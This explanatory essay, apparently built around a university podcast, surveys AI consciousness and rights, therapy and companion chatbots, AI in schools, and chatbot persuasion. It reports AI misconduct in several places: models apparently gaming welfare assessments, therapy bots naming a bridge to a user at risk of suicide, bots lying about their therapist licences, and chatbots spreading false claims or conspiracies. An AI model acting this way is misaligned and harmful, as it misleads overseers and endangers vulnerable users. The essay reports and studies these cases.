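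An opponent can say that a being without feelings doesn't really want anything, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. If he is right, a machine that was conscious but had no feelings could matter about as much as a person. Yet it would add nothing to Davies's sum of happiness, so someone maximising that sum would dismantle it for parts.

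### Will we be able to tell?

Many philosophers now share Davies's uncertainty. Schwitzgebel defends it in a book and is more pessimistic, arguing that we will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before we know whether they are conscious. Experts are divided. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says it already exists.

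Davies hopes that a good theory will one day give us a consciousness detector. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland (2024) explains why a theory may not be enough to tell us whether a machine is conscious. All our evidence about consciousness comes from living organisms. Suppose experiments showed beyond doubt that people are conscious of whatever enters their global workspace. The workspace might produce consciousness by itself or only in living tissue, and the results would be the same either way. To tell which, we would need to know why a workspace gives rise to experience at all, and no theory explains that, a limit McClelland calls an "epistemic wall".

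He is agnostic about future AI that has every proposed marker of consciousness. He thinks doubts that the AI of 2024 was conscious are well founded, so he is more willing than Davies to say the LLMs of that time were not. He also thinks we can learn enough about sentience, as opposed to consciousness in general, to guide our decisions.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful than Davies that a machine could be conscious. He argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but in a brain it is hard to separate what the cells do from what they are. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon copy would need a matching metabolism. If Seth is right, Davies's puzzle about hardware, code and instances doesn't arise for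 ordinary computers, and his light-bulb machine wouldn't feel happiness.

Seth's examples are good evidence that brains are unlike computers, but weaker evidence that only something like a brain can be conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that defenders of this view have not explained why a non-living system couldn't have experiences. He adds that a solar-powered robot that found its own energy and replaced its own parts might meet their minimal criteria for self-maintenance.

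According to Will and colleagues, Chalmers reviewed the available tests this year and concluded that none can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that the evidence for and against is currently weak. Anthropic's attempts to assess the welfare of its models show one difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that internal measurements of one model's emotions showed markedly more happiness once the model had identified the welfare team as the questioner. He suspects that models are learning to do well on the assessment.

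AI rights are a concern even before anyone knows whether a machine could be conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that conscious, person-like systems would plausibly deserve self-determination and citizenship, and that in an emergency we would sometimes have to save them instead of humans. If we did this for systems that feel nothing, we would be sacrificing people for tools. Rights could also conflict with the safety measures McKee wants, because switching off or confining a dangerous system might wrong it if it had a right to run. Schwitzgebel expects companies to sway public opinion in both directions, with some denying that their products are conscious so that nobody worries about their welfare, and others hinting at consciousness so that customers grow attached.

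## What is AI doing to therapy, friendship, education and news?

AI's effect in each of these areas seems to depend largely on the chatbot's setup and what the user asks it to do. Davies has said a good deal publicly about education but almost nothing about companionship or news.

### Therapy and companionship

In the notes for episode #98, Davies and Hellemans ask why people are turning to AI for therapy and romance. Surely part of the reason is that chatbots are cheap and available at any hour. Companies also design some of these products to encourage attachment. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), companion chatbots have names, personalities and memories, and many let the user choose a voice and decide whether the character may flirt.

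Estimates of how commonly people use AI for therapy and companionship vary widely. A presenter on WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, cited a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked them as the top use of generative AI. That ranking came from online posts, so it shows what people talk about more than what they do most. OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 found that about 2% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That is still a great many conversations, and it doesn't include companion apps. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, in which 52% of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. *Psychiatric Times* puts the figure for adults at about 16%.

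Davies's panel on social connections with AI took place on 9 February 2026, three weeks before the episode, and included a science fiction writer and two other researchers. Carleton University's *The Place of AI in the City* (2026) lists the panel's questions, including what a friendship with a machine might lack and whether such friendships will change what people expect of each other. It doesn't give Davies's answers. His 2022 essay implies that users can't know whether an AI companion feels anything for them, but that a lonely person may feel better either way.

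There is evidence that a therapy chatbot can help. Nick Jacobson developed a chatbot called Therabot. The podcast listing *AI Therapy Deep Dive* describes him as one of the first researchers to run a clinical trial of AI therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and Therabot users improved more than the waiting-list group.

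The trial needed a waiting-list group because many people with depression get somewhat better without treatment. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the therapy itself from the effects of having something attentive to talk to or expecting to improve. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. The researchers had built Therabot for therapy and watched its conversations for signs of danger, which nobody does for a teenager confiding in an ordinary companion app.

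Jared Moore, a computer scientist who discussed his work on The Thinking Mind Podcast, tested what happens without that care. For *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses* (2025), he and his colleagues wrote messages like those a person with delusions or suicidal thoughts might send, and checked chatbots' replies against standards for human therapists. In one, the user mentions losing a job and then asks for the tall bridges in New York. A therapist would notice the possible suicide risk, but some chatbots expressed sympathy and named a bridge. Human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots less than 60%. According to the notes to *You Seem Lonely. Have a Robot w/ Stevie Chancellor*, an interview with one of Moore's co-authors, the chatbots sold for therapy did worse than general-purpose models.

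These results are compatible because Moore's team chose hard cases and scored single replies, while the Therabot trial measured how people felt after weeks of use. A chatbot could help most of its users and still fail the few in the most danger. Newer models may also do better on Moore's tests. Users can't judge a therapy bot's quality from its label, though. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Studio therapy chatbots lie about being licensed therapists* reports that when a reporter asked therapy bots on Meta's platform about their credentials, most gave licence numbers and listed degrees. One claimed a doctorate and ten years' experience.

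Companionship is harder to assess than therapy because there is no agreed symptom to measure. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend*, an interview with the psychologist Paul Bloom, opens with some of the worst cases. In one, Laura Reiley learned that her daughter had confided in an AI therapist before taking her own life. Reiley fears that AI companions make it easier to avoid talking to people "about the hardest things, including suicide". Such cases don't establish how often chatbots do harm, or whether the person would otherwise have talked to anyone.

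Bloom has argued elsewhere that loneliness is useful as well as painful, because it pushes people to repair their relationships or become better company. An AI friend that is never bored or offended removes that pressure. This is a good reason to worry about a fifteen-year-old who is still learning how to get on with people, but much less of a reason to worry about a housebound widower of ninety. Bloom thinks it would be cruel to deny such people the comfort.

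### Education

Davies gave colleagues a talk called "Teaching Thinking in the Age of Large Language Models" on 20 September 2023, months before students asked about ChatGPT for episode #73, in May 2024. According to the abstract in Carleton University's *In-Person Professional Development Talk* (2023), having an AI do the writing endangers the critical thinking that learning to write "(likely) teaches". The abstract ends with the promise of "an onerous solution", which it doesn't describe.

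The solution to students using AI for writing assignments is almost certainly handwriting. In *How Instructors Can Adapt to Artificial Intelligence in Writing Assignments*, a handout for a talk, Davies (2023) says that the only way to be sure students are writing is to have them write in class, by hand. He recommends large index cards, because students can shuffle, rewrite or throw them away as they edit. In his plan, the instructor and teaching assistants help while the students write, ideally in a separate writing lab so that this doesn't take up lecture time.

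Davies reaches this conclusion by ruling out the easier options. He says about 90% of students use LLMs for school work and that LLM essays get decent marks. Instructors can't reliably tell how much of an essay came from an AI. Cutting off the internet in the classroom doesn't help either, because some models run on a laptop without a connection. Davies assumes that any student with a computer will use an LLM.

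That argument is convincing about cheating, but the claim about thinking needs separate support. Davies told The Charlatan in 2023 that he and many other professors strongly believe that "learning how to write is learning how to think". He doubted that students would gain as much from editing text that an AI had written. His handout cites two studies of writing and critical thinking, one of them from a general biology course in 2007. They support the use of writing assignments, but they can't show that an hour with index cards teaches as much as two weeks on a researched essay. Davies acknowledged to the newspaper that students writing in class have little time and no sources available.

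Both hosts have been involved in Carleton's response to AI. The announcement of the 2023 talk says that Davies "is on the AI in education task force", but not what he did there. The provost convened the university's main group on the subject in February 2023, and its report lists Hellemans as a member but not Davies. He may have joined after the report was last updated in August, or the task force may have been a different group.

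The group's report, Carleton University's *AI in Teaching at Carleton* (2023), is more favorable to AI than Davies's handout. It recommended treating AI use in assessed work as misconduct unless the instructor had allowed it, but it also encouraged instructors to experiment. In line with Davies's view of detection, it discouraged AI detectors, partly because they wrongly flag the work of non-native English speakers. It also suggested work in class but warned that students with disabilities may need more time, which is a serious practical problem for compulsory handwriting.

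Carleton has since published a framework that lets individual instructors "choose not to engage with AI at all" and always requires a human to do the final marking (Carleton University, 2026). Some of Davies's colleagues have reached a position similar to his. Carleton University's *Critical Thinking Age of AI* describes a humanities professor, Dolansky, who has her students write their essays in class despite the extra time and effort. She still values AI as a research tool.

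So does Davies, whose October 2025 talk for graduate students was about using generative AI "without hindering learning", according to Carleton University's *Cog Sci Colloquium Oct 1st Generative Artificial Intelligence GenAI*. There's no contradiction, because a researcher who already knows how to write mainly needs the finished paper, while a first-year student's essay is useful only as practice.

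Recent experiments mostly support that distinction. In the one that made headlines, a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The researchers wrote that the ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and Open Access Government's *Learning with AI* quotes this as a warning to schools.

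The study is weak evidence of lasting damage. Only 18 people came back for the final session, and lower brain connectivity during a task may just mean that the task was easier. Bruff, in *On the Sensibility of Cognitive Outsourcing*, leaves the brain measurements to neuroscientists but objects to the assignment, an essay like those in American college entrance tests. People with no reason to care about an essay might sensibly hand it to a machine, and their doing so is little evidence of how they would treat work that mattered to them.

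*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, tested learning more directly. Nearly a thousand students in Turkish high schools practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
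|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | **17% lower** |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did better while they could use the chatbot but worse once they lost it, and Davies fears the same will happen with writing. Students whose chatbot gave hints avoided this harm, but they did no better in the exam, despite more than doubling their practice scores. So a good mark on work done with AI does not reliably show what the student has learned.

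AI can also teach well. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a good physics class at Harvard, using 194 students. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons with able, motivated students, so the result may not hold for a whole degree.

None of these experiments compared handwriting in class with essays that students drafted at home with an AI coach, so Davies's remedy is plausible but untested. The problem may also continue after university. Bowdoin College's *AI and Critical Thinking* describes a 2025 survey in which office workers who had more trust in the AI's answers reported thinking less critically about them. The workers were judging themselves, and the survey can't show whether the trust or the less critical thinking came first. But the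 pattern suggests that people check AI output best in fields they already know, and students have not yet had the chance to learn a field well.

### News

Davies's guest on episode 72, in April 2024, was Gordon Pennycook, a Canadian psychologist now at Cornell University. Pennycook studied errors in reasoning as a doctoral student. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Gordon Pennycook*, he says he started studying misinformation because he began a research post at Yale in 2016, during the uproar about fake news in the American election. He shared an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that sounds funny, for a study of people who find meaningless sentences profound.

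Besides the question about generative AI, Carleton University's *Fake News with Dr. Gordon Pennycook* (2024) lists one on how bias, intuition and rationality affect how people read the news, the subject of Pennycook's best-known work. Many psychologists think people believe false stories because they want to, and reason towards whatever conclusion suits their side. Pennycook puts more of the blame on people not stopping to think, or "unthinkingness" in the title of his conversation with the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll (Carroll (2025), in *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them*).

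If Pennycook is right, good evidence should change minds, even about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used AI to test this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They released the paper two days after the podcast episode, so Pennycook very likely knew the results when he spoke to Davies.

The experiment involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue them out of their belief. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 would typically end near 64. The effect was still there two months later.

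Leaflets and fact-checks rarely do as well. The AI probably did better because it could answer the particular evidence that had convinced each person, which a general article can't do. The result supports Pennycook's account of why people believe such theories, though most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. They had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a committed believer at home may never ask a chatbot for the other side.

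The same skill works in elections. For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Pennycook and colleagues had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. The table shows how far people who had favoured the other side moved on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Election | Participants | Average movement towards the chatbot's candidate |
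|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 4 points for Harris, 1.5 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | About 10 points |

Four points is a large effect for American politics, where television advertisements barely change anyone's mind. The change was in a rating, though, not in votes, and campaigns can't easily get voters who oppose them to talk to their chatbot. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and they became much less effective when the researchers told them not to. But some of their claims were false, and in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

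This complicates the hopeful reading of the conspiracy experiment, because people responded to what looked like evidence and most of them had no quick way to check it. In a further study from 2026, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory with more than 2,700 Americans who were unsure about it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to prevent the increase.

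A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, undid the new belief. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that the truth has some advantage in these arguments. Companies could build that instruction into their products, but a propagandist running their own model would leave it out.
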